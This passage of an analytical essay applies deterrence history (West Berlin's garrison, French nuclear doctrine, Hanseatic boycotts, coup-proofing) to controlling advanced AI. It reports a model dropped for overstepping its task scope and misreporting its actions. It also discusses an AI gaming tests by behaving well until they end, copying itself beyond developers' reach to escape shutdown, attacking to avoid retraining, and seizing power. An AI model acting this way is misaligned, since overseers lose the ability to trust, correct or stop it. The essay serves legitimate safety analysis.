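| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | about −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | about −15 |
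| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

The troops in these scenarios were near the fighting, but nobody had attacked them. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports two later experiments in which Musgrave and Ward asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on US troops stationed abroad. The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern of answers fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave and Ward published a journal article on the tripwire effect in 2023.

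These results undermine the idea that an angry public would force a reluctant president to fight. They are weaker evidence about a president who already wants to respond, or about what a foreign leader would expect. Survey respondents may also react more calmly to hypothetical deaths than they would to real ones.

### What defenders of tripwires can reply

One defence of the tripwire argument comes from data on where American forces are stationed. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) examined threats to American allies since the Second World War. Deterrence succeeded more often when a larger share of American military capability was on the ally's own territory, and failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside it. If only fighting power mattered, forces close enough to intervene should have helped too. Gartzke and Kagotani argue that stationing forces nearby leaves the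 United States free to stay out, which makes its intentions harder to read.

The finding doesn't settle the matter, because troops on an ally's territory can also start fighting sooner, and many of these deployments were much larger than a tripwire. Abigail Post and Todd Sechser found that mobilising forces during a crisis makes threats more effective, but probably by shifting the local military balance rather than by making it harder for leaders to back down (abstract in Lewis 2024, *Trigger Warning*). They studied threats meant to make an opponent change course, which may work differently from threats meant to deter an opponent from acting.

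*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even small forces can deter an attack without nuclear weapons behind them. The reason it gives is that nationalism, in any country, leaves the defender little choice but to fight after an attack on its soldiers. Musgrave and Ward's experiments count against a strong version of that claim, at least for Americans.

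A better reply applies only to Berlin, where the possible response to an attack was nuclear war. By the inequality above, even a modest increase in the probability of that response can matter a great deal. Korea in 1950 and Belgium in 1914 are poor guides here, because the attackers expected a conventional war that they could win quickly. Reiter and Poast also concede that capturing West Berlin might have given the Soviets little military advantage, so a *fait accompli* was less tempting there. But the same arithmetic can make the garrison look unnecessary. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war was enough to deter an attack, the Soviets might have seen that much risk in attacking a city under American protection even without 7,000 soldiers in it.

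### Whose strength protected Berlin?

Even if the garrison did deter an attack, West Berlin is weak evidence against the superiority thesis. The United States was at least as powerful as the Soviet Union, and its leaders were about as intelligent. A weak city survived because a strong country had committed itself to defending it, as we would expect under the parity version of the thesis. A case would count against the thesis only if the weaker party supplied the response itself.

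Schelling mentions two small countries that tried to make their resistance automatic. In April 1940 Switzerland told every soldier that it would fight if attacked, and that any order to the contrary was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an attack even if the government gave no order, to treat orders to stop as false and to ignore threats of bombing. Such rules prevent an attacker from winning by frightening or capturing a few leaders, as Pizarro did in Peru. But they make a response more certain without making it stronger, so they do little to deter an enemy who can easily absorb it. A small nuclear arsenal might solve that problem by making the response more damaging.

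Schelling's other examples depend on someone else's strength or restraint. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off mainland China that they could not easily leave. The United States then had to either help defend the island or watch its ally suffer a military disaster. Gandhi's followers stopped trains by lying on the tracks, which works only if the driver would rather stop than kill them.

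### Test results as tripwires for AI

Several AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are meant to work like a tripwire. A company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the results pass a set level, the company is supposed to hold the model back or add safeguards.

OpenAI stopped a release in September 2026 because of a related kind of test. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations described by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. One concerned staying within the authorised scope of a task, and the other concerned reporting what the model had done (Kanchwala,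 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). These evaluations tested alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, rather than dangerous abilities. Still, a bad result led to a halt, as it is supposed to under a capability threshold.

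This arrangement lacks Schelling's third step, a commitment that is hard to escape. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision, and it stood to lose sales by cancelling the launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for an apparently unilateral decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for it. The criticism is sound even if OpenAI judged this case well, because the company remains free to go ahead with the next launch. The United States also had good reasons to back down over Berlin, and it put soldiers there to make backing down harder. A law barring the release of any model that fails a specified test, with a regulator able to enforce it, would do something similar for AI.

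Such a law would restrain the company more reliably than it would restrain the AI. Soviet troops could not have overrun the garrison without the world noticing. But tests judge an AI by its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. GPT-6.1 Astra did not conceal its faults well enough to pass, but a more capable model might. A hostile AI could also attempt a *fait accompli*, for example by copying itself onto computers its developers don't control before they decide what to do.

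At least at first, people can cut the power to a data centre without being cleverer than the AI running in it, so unlike the West Berliners they don't need an ally as powerful as their adversary. Cancelling a launch is a much milder response, because the model can remain on the company's computers. If copies were already running elsewhere, people would have to find them all and shut them down. They might then need help from another AI about as capable as the first, and would have to trust it.

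## Small nuclear arsenals against large ones

West Berlin depended on an American promise. Charles de Gaulle, who became president of France in 1959, doubted that the United States would keep such promises once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. He wanted France to be able to answer an attack with its own nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's advantage was in force, since it had far more soldiers, land and warheads. France is a better test of the superiority thesis than West Berlin because the weaker party intended to respond on its own.

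### Why a small force might be enough

The retired general Pierre Gallois developed the theory behind the policy, which the French call *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (1964) explained the theory's reasoning that the Soviet Union might accept 20 million deaths to destroy the United States but would accept far fewer to destroy France, so a much smaller force could protect France. Gallois thought that if Hungary had been able to cause as much destruction as three Hiroshimas in November 1956, the Soviet Union would probably have negotiated instead of crushing the uprising.

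The condition that applied to Berlin applies here too. The chance of retaliation times the attacker's loss must exceed its gain:

*p* × *L* > *G*.

The size of the attacker's arsenal does not appear in this condition, so extra warheads help the attacker only if they lower *p*, for example by destroying the weaker side's weapons before they can be launched.

Suppose the weaker side has 40 warheads, and each has only a 5% chance of surviving a first strike, getting past the defences and exploding on its target. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.95 to the power of 40, or 13%, so the chance that at least one arrives is 87%. The attacker should hold back unless it would gain more than 87% of what it would lose in a single nuclear explosion. If better defences cut each warhead's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one arrives falls to 33%, and the weaker side would need about 200 warheads to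 restore the 87% chance.

This calculation assumes that the warheads fail independently. Suppose instead that half the time a surprise attack destroys the whole force on the ground, and that otherwise each warhead has a 10% chance of arriving. The average is still 5% per warhead, but the chance that at least one arrives is now only 49%. Adding bombs at the same bases could not raise that chance above 50%, but hiding a few in a submarine could.

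*p* depends on more than whether the victim's weapons survive. The victim must also know whom to hit, which is easier after a missile attack than after a smuggled bomb explodes. Its leaders must also be willing to fire, even though the attacker could then destroy their country. In 1959 Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of France's Atomic Energy Commission, warned de Gaulle that starting a strategic nuclear exchange would be "tantamount to national suicide", even under threat of invasion. If there is only a 10% chance that the leaders would fire, *p* in the first example drops from 87% to about 9%, and the attacker's loss must be more than 11 times its gain to deter it. Finally, *L* is large only if the attacker values something within range. A government usually values its cities, but a terrorist group may have no territory to lose.

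### Forty bombs that could not reach Moscow

France built 40 bombs, with 36 Mirage IV aircraft to carry them, and put the first on alert in 1964. Pelopidas and Philippe, in *Unfit for purpose*, argue that this force was not a credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest. A 1959 French air force note had suggested about 40 bombers for a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities, in which France would destroy two. The note estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to attack alone. The aircraft France bought was also smaller than the one in the plan. After refuelling in the air, it could fly at most 860 miles, but Moscow was still 1,350 miles away.

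De Gaulle said that to be certain of deterring an attack, France needed to be able to kill as many Russians as there were French people, about 48 million. The American columnist Joseph Alsop estimated that one plane would get its bomb to a target. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, bombing a city such as Leningrad or Kiev would have killed 40,000 to 130,000 people.

Gallois set a lower standard, in which the attacker only had to be unsure whether France could do unacceptable damage. But he also insisted that some of the French force had to survive a first strike, and it probably would not have. In 1972 British intelligence judged that a Soviet missile attack would very likely destroy all 18 of France's missile silos, and that the bombers' prospects were very poor. France could keep a missile submarine at sea continuously only after its third one entered service, by 1974.

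The Soviet Union did not attack France in those ten years, but the American arsenal is a more likely reason than the French one. De Gaulle told a minister in 1963 that the French force was "the starter", meaning that using it would pull the United States into the war. To that extent, France still depended on a stronger ally, as West Berlin did.

France is better placed today. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it had about 290 warheads in January 2026, against perhaps 4,400 in Russia's usable stockpile. In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in France's warhead total since 1992 (CSIS, *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*). He also said that France would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal (Euronews, 2026). Gallois's reasoning implies that this secrecy should help France, because an attacker would be less sure of what it had to destroy.

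### North Korea and Pakistan

North Korea has a smaller arsenal and a more hostile relationship with its main adversary. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. The estimate has doubled since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply that the United States has roughly 3,700 usable warheads.

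If each of the 60 had the 5% chance of arriving from the earlier example, the chance that at least one would arrive is 95%. The true chances are secret and may be very different. The target might also be Seoul or Tokyo, in which case *L* depends on how much American leaders care about their allies' cities.

No country has invaded North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but this is weak evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason. No country invaded between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and that test either. During those years North Korea relied on an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul.

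A nuclear arsenal also does not deter every kind of attack. Pakistan has about 170 warheads, but in May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases, including some that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. India could attack because Pakistan was unlikely to risk its own destruction over limited damage. The weaker side's nuclear threat is much less believable in response to a limited attack than when its survival is at stake.

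### Why nuclear weapons protect better than they coerce

For the same reason, nuclear weapons are of little use for making demands. In *Standoffs* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 "compellent" threats between 1918 and 2001, in which a state threatened force unless another state changed its behaviour. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those without. Even when only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors, so the study found no evidence that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, though it did not establish that they make them less effective.

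Their explanation is that a nuclear bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it. Using one would also turn much of the world against the attacker. A state might accept that to survive, but not to win a territorial dispute. In 1982, Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

Three reviewers tested this argument in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-15*. Kyle Beardsley pointed out that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so they may already have been pursuing harder goals. Dan Reiter noted that overt nuclear threats have been rare, and the roundtable's introduction counts 19. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, also think that most studies don't properly account for which threats states choose to make.

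Nina Tannenwald argued that much of Sechser and Fuhrmann's case also applies to deterrence. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power. Because the 210 episodes are all compellent threats, they cannot show that nuclear weapons deter better than they compel. That claim rests on the difference in stakes, which is plausible but much harder to measure because successful deterrence leaves no event to count.

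### Accidents and near misses

A country that relies on nuclear deterrence also risks starting a war by mistake. *Too Close for Comfort* (Aghlani, 2015) summarises a report from Chatham House, a London think tank, that documents 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used inadvertently. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, four Soviet submarines in the Atlantic had authority to launch a nuclear attack without Moscow's approval, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016). In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

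None of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, but that doesn't show that the safeguards worked. The Chatham House report found that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol, as Taipei Times (2014) reported. Nobody can rely on that happening every time. A defence that looks safe in any given year can also be dangerous over a lifetime. For illustration, if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance over 50 years would be 39%.

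Small nuclear forces have accidents too. A French Mirage IV once took off from its base at Orange carrying a nuclear bomb, and de Gaulle's chief of staff never told him. Heat from the plutonium in France's first operational bomb could crack the explosives around it, and engineers did not finish the safety tests until 16 months after the bomb entered service. A country whose weapons might not survive a first strike also has more reason to launch quickly when warned of an attack, which makes both retaliation and a mistaken launch more likely.

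### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar form of deterrence for countries competing over AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The paper argues that a state close to building a superintelligence would endanger its rivals either way, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would put everyone at risk if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start.

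The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders might then tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly spoil the training run. The next stage would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and the last would be missile strikes. To keep the conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these stages clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

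The proposal does not require the saboteur to be ahead in AI, because damaging a data centre is much easier than building one. Hackers and disloyal staff could still harm a buried data centre, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimate would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that this standoff already exists. The standoff works only if every major government takes superintelligence seriously, knows that the others do too, and expects them to act. States have rarely struck first even against more obvious dangers, and North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. A government might also hide its AI project or spread it over many sites. Human saboteurs will probably achieve less as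 AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors.

Mowshowitz also asks what a few months' delay would be worth. This is a serious problem because MAIM works mainly by keeping a rival from its goal, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes it, so a rival that can repair the damage and carry on loses little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if projects become hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades, and they want governments to use the time to agree on ways to check what each is building.

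### Promising not to use overwhelming power

Fear of a rival's AI could also start a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. They note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

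A large sacrifice made now would do little to prove that a government will keep its word. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding attack while it is still vulnerable, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice and break its word later. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a state that dominates the world may no longer need a good one. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds once they have the power.

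Patell and Guest think it would be more promising to place valuable assets in escrow, so that the United States would forfeit them if it broke its commitment. More speculatively, the United States could build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help with such an attack. But other countries would struggle to verify this, and each system would have to pass the same limits on to the systems it helped build. A modest amount of reassurance might be enough to prevent a war if adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance or whether the United States would abuse it.

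MAIM and demonstrations of restraint both work by influencing governments, so they might delay the creation of a hostile superintelligence but would not deter one that already existed. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an AI produced by runaway self-improvement might be as hard for people to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds.

### What could anyone threaten an AI with?

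Greater intelligence does not automatically make an attacker harder to deter. If the probability of retaliation times the resulting loss (*p* × *L*) really exceeded the gain from attacking (*G*), a very intelligent AI should see this at least as clearly as a Soviet general would have. Its intelligence would matter mainly because it might find ways to lower *p*. It could disable people's means of retaliation before it acted, conceal that it was responsible, or correctly predict that they would not carry out their threat.

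Defenders can threaten to delete an AI, but an AI can have many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a single AI researcher working together. If they all pursue the same goals, deleting one does little to hinder the others. The AI would then benefit from the same arithmetic as a small nuclear arsenal. If 40 copies on separate computers each had an independent 5% chance of escaping a shutdown, there would be an 87% chance that at least one escaped.

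All copies of an AI would need chips and electricity, so people could threaten to destroy data centres on a huge scale. That would badly damage an economy that relied on them, so an AI might doubt that anyone would do it in response to a small violation. Like Pakistan in 2025, people would have a threat too drastic for most situations they faced.

It is also hard to know what a hostile AI would mind losing. French planners could safely assume that Soviet leaders wanted Moscow to survive. An AI might care about its own survival only as a means to another goal, and accept deletion if a successor would pursue that goal. Without knowing its goals, people cannot estimate *L* or *G*, so they cannot tell whether their threat is large enough.

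A threat also works only if the AI expects to do better by holding back. Soviet leaders could keep their country by leaving France alone. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it may think it has little to lose by attacking. To deter it, people would have to promise to reward good behaviour, and the AI would have to believe them. People would also have to worry about what the AI would do once it no longer feared them. As with the governments that Patell and Guest discuss, promises an AI made while weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave once strong.

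Deterrence is more plausible while an AI still depends on people to run power stations and make replacement chips, because those people could threaten to stop cooperating, much as medieval merchants could threaten to stop trading with a ruler.

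## Merchant boycotts of medieval rulers

Medieval merchants who traded abroad took their wealth to places where a foreign ruler controlled the soldiers and the courts. The ruler could seize their goods or stand by while a mob did. Around 1241, in the English town of Boston, a Flemish merchant accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put six of them in the stocks and took their silver. Rulers had the advantage in force, and foreign merchants could rarely retaliate by attacking, because stone castles favoured defenders and a distant port was expensive to attack.

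Merchants could stay away from a ruler who overcharged them. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff, twice the rate in Islamic law. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler dropped the extra charge.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used game theory to work out when such boycotts could protect merchants. They concluded that merchants needed a guild, an organisation that could call a boycott and make its members keep to it. Greif later expanded the argument in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, which also traces how German merchants learned to organise.

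### Why victims could not protect themselves

A ruler who robs a merchant gains once, but loses the tax on any trade that stops as a result. Let *S* be the value of what the ruler takes and *T* the yearly tax lost, after the costs of running the market. Let *δ* be the weight the ruler gives to next year's income compared with this year's. Robbery does not pay if

*S* ≤ *T* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.9, the ruler should treat the loss of one mark a year, starting next year, as a loss of nine marks today.

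The merchants' weak point is *T*. In a busy market, the ruler loses almost no tax when one merchant leaves, because others sell similar goods to the same customers. In the model, once trade has reached its most valuable level, the last merchant to arrive adds nothing. Boycotts by the victims alone cannot protect trade at that level, however patient the ruler is. Word of mouth doesn't solve the problem if news of each robbery reaches only a few of the victim's friends.

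Suppose 1,000 merchants each bring 100 marks' worth of goods a year, and the ruler nets 5% of their value in tax. If *n* of them stay away, total trade falls by *n*²/10 marks, so the first few departures barely reduce trade, but each one reduces it more than the one before. The ruler can rob a merchant of 20 marks.

| Who stays away | Trade lost per year (marks) | Tax lost per year | Value of that loss today |
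|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| The victim and 19 friends | 40 | 2 | 18 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 100,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |

A ruler profits from robbing one merchant if only 20 people react. If everyone leaves, the ruler does not profit from robbing one merchant or all 1,000, which would bring in 20,000 marks.

But a complete boycott is hard to maintain. As merchants leave, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler, who can offer them good terms and has a reason to honour those terms. If half the merchants in the example went back, trade would recover to 75% of its old level. The ruler's loss would fall to 11,250 marks, and robbing everyone would become profitable. In the model, a boycott announced by the guild holds only if merchants expect the ruler to rob anyone who breaks it. Greif rejects this as implausible, since a ruler short of trade would more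 likely welcome them.

Guilds therefore needed a way to punish their own members. Many guilds had exclusive trading privileges in their home towns, and a member who broke a boycott could lose those privileges. Flemish rules of 1240 barred offenders from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants. In Genoa, the city government enforced boycotts instead of a guild. During one boycott in the 1340s, a sick Genoese merchant took the shortest way home, through the boycotted city. His father had to justify the journey to the board of overseas trade, which accepted the excuse because the son had carried no goods.

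Harbord and von der Fehr (2011) dispute this step in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, arguing that guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members for breaking boycotts. If so, merchants could have organised more easily than Greif and his colleagues thought. The German towns did punish offenders, but that doesn't prove punishment was necessary.

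### The embargoes of Bruges and Norway

In 1252 the Flemish city of Bruges granted German merchants extensive privileges, and they set up a permanent office there, called a *Kontor*. Bruges then repeatedly violated those privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation Bruges signed a new agreement. It kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went back to mistreating the Germans. Greif attributes the difference to the weakness of the *Kontor*, which had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges and so could not stop merchants in Germany from coming to trade during the next boycott.

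In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, the German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler recorded a famine so great that the Norwegians had to make amends. The towns also learned to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to take part in the boycott, the other towns shut its merchants out of every *Kontor* (foreign trading post).

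From 1307 to 1309 German merchants boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, to make the city honour its agreements. Bruges gave in and respected the new charters, and Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years.

Another dispute began around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate German merchants for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. The Hansa, the league of German trading towns, held its first general assembly in 1356 and took control of the *Kontor*. Two years later it imposed an embargo and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to buy off individual towns. Kampen, which was not a Hansa member, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges settled, and the two sides wrote down the merchants' privileges in enough detail to rule out one-sided interpretations.

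The German merchants' embargoes worked better as the merchants became more disciplined, which is what the theory predicts. But there were too few embargoes to separate the effect of discipline from that of other changes, such as the Germans' growing share of trade. Norway was also unusually vulnerable because it imported food through a narrow strait.

Merchants could also win a promise through a boycott without becoming any safer. Genoa stopped trading with the Persian city of Tabriz after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Four years later the ruler promised compensation and better treatment, and the merchants returned. Robbers then took goods worth 200,000 lire and killed many of the merchants. A later ruler invited the Italians back, but they stayed away because he could not guarantee their safety.

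### Protection or profiteering?

Some economic historians think this account is far too favorable to guilds. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) argues that guilds mainly sought monopoly profits for their members at everyone else's expense, and shared those profits with political elites in return for the privileges that made them possible. Ogilvie accepts that guilds sometimes did things that may have helped the economy grow. That article assesses the guilds of particular occupations, but Ogilvie and Dessí had already modeled collusion between rulers and merchant guilds. They conclude that the historical evidence strongly supports their model and refutes the existing theories.

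Greif makes two arguments against the monopoly theory. The first, that it cannot explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, is weak because a share of the profits would be reason enough. The second is that monopolists restrict trade to raise prices, whereas trade grew after merchants obtained guarantees of security. For example, Genoa's trade with North Africa had never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160, but rose to 1,057 lire a year after a security agreement in 1161 that cut customs duties only slightly. In his chapter, however, Greif attributes the agreement's success to a political alliance between Genoa and the North African ruler. The growth therefore suggests that merchants valued security, but not that boycotts provided it.

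The two theories can both be partly right, since a guild could both frighten a ruler and overcharge its customers. Greif describes how the Hansa later crushed rival traders, whether or not those rivals were more efficient. The superiority thesis depends mainly on whether merchants could hurt a stronger ruler by leaving, and Bruges's attempt to bribe Cologne is good evidence that they could. But Ogilvie's criticism suggests that an organised group that a strong party needs may secure a good deal for itself and leave everyone else worse off.

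### Being needed is not enough

The merchants had leverage only as long as rulers needed them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people. Binder fears that full automation could put every government in that position.

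The merchants also had to be able to withhold what the ruler needed. Medieval lords needed their serfs, but serfs lived on the lord's land, and he could force them to work. The ruler of Bruges could not make a merchant in Lübeck load a ship. People who depended on an AI for food, money and information, or who lived under its surveillance, might be closer to the serfs' position. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

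### Legal rights as a reason to keep trading

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using trade to keep the peace between people and AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Under present law, AI systems are their developers' property, and one that expects to be retrained or switched off has little reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game with made-up payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

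A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. If each side gains 3 from every trade, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. AIs would also have property to lose, so fines could deter them from breaking the law.

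This calculation ignores that people, and perhaps AIs, value gains now more than gains later. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this would generally just require more trades, but that is too optimistic. If each side values the next trade at *δ* times the present one, then even endless trade is worth only 3 / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's or more, which seems plausible. With one trade a year, both would need extraordinary patience. Trade must therefore be large and frequent enough to outweigh what an attacker could seize. Even then, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too.

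The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that could remain true even after AIs do every job better, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers, since people do not need chips to live. But an AI short of energy, which people do need, would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein concede that legal rights for AIs would not protect people who had nothing left to offer.

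Comparative advantage did not save working horses, which became surplus once engines could do their work for less than the cost of keeping them. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade, but the stronger one may still gain more by taking the weaker one's land and energy.

### How long would AI need people?

AI currently depends almost completely on people. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a population of AIs could keep growing if every human died only if it could run and repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres to put them in. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people.

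Forecasts of when this will change differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), put the chance below 10% within 20 years and gave a median estimate of 50 years.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines take longer to improve than software. Robots still don't have hands as good as a human's, and a robot that breaks down every week is not worth buying. Chip factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every worker in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting production might take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

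The supply of robots also limits how quickly AI could replace people. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision gears caps production of humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but the transition would be slower. Once AI could do any human cognitive work, electricity generation would take about four years to double, and more people might work in factories at first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise expects AI to direct human workers at first.

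These estimates suggest that people would keep some leverage for several years after AI became smarter than them. That would be an exception to the superiority thesis, because even a clever AI needs someone to make its chips. But Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might invent microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so might not need many robots.

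People could also lose most of their leverage well before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry going without people. Once AI production reached that point, a complete walkout would slow it down but no longer stop it. If the number of indispensable workers fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, an AI could afford to pay them very well, or might coerce them. Rival companies and countries would also be tempted to break a boycott, and no organisation could punish them as the Hansa punished Bremen.

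People would also need to know when to stop cooperating. Merchants knew when a ruler had robbed them, but a hostile AI could behave well for as long as it needed human workers. Salib and Goldstein note that trade keeps the peace in their model only if neither side knows in advance when it will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, neither would have a reason to keep the peace then, so neither could trust the other in the trade before it, and so on back to the first. An AI that expected to be self-sufficient in ten years would have a rough end date for trade, and people who expected the same would have a reason to shut it down first.

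## Governments that kept their armies from seizing power

Merchants could punish a ruler only by staying away, but soldiers can remove one because they are already in the country and hold most of the weapons. A government that wants protection from invaders and rebels therefore has to arm people who could overthrow it. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asks how an army can be strong enough to carry out any order and still do only what civilians have authorised. The army has the advantage in force, and its officers often know more about war, but they are about as intelligent as the politicians they serve.

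### How often armies try

Powell and Thyne still update the list of coups they published in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count any illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive, and call it a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By one count, the list contains 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, though the newest entries will change those totals slightly. In August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and said that substantial revisions would follow.

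Across more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, the average country saw a coup attempt about once every 25 years. At these rates, a government has a 2% chance of falling to a coup in any one year and a 33% chance over 20 years. Success rates vary widely by country. All 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, while nine of 13 in Haiti succeeded.

A success rate of one half understates how well governments stop coups, because many plots never reach an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a wider definition and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the cases where they acted, but in only 41% if the conspiracies count as failures too. Neither rate includes officers who considered a coup and decided against it, because nobody can count them.

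### When a general stays loyal

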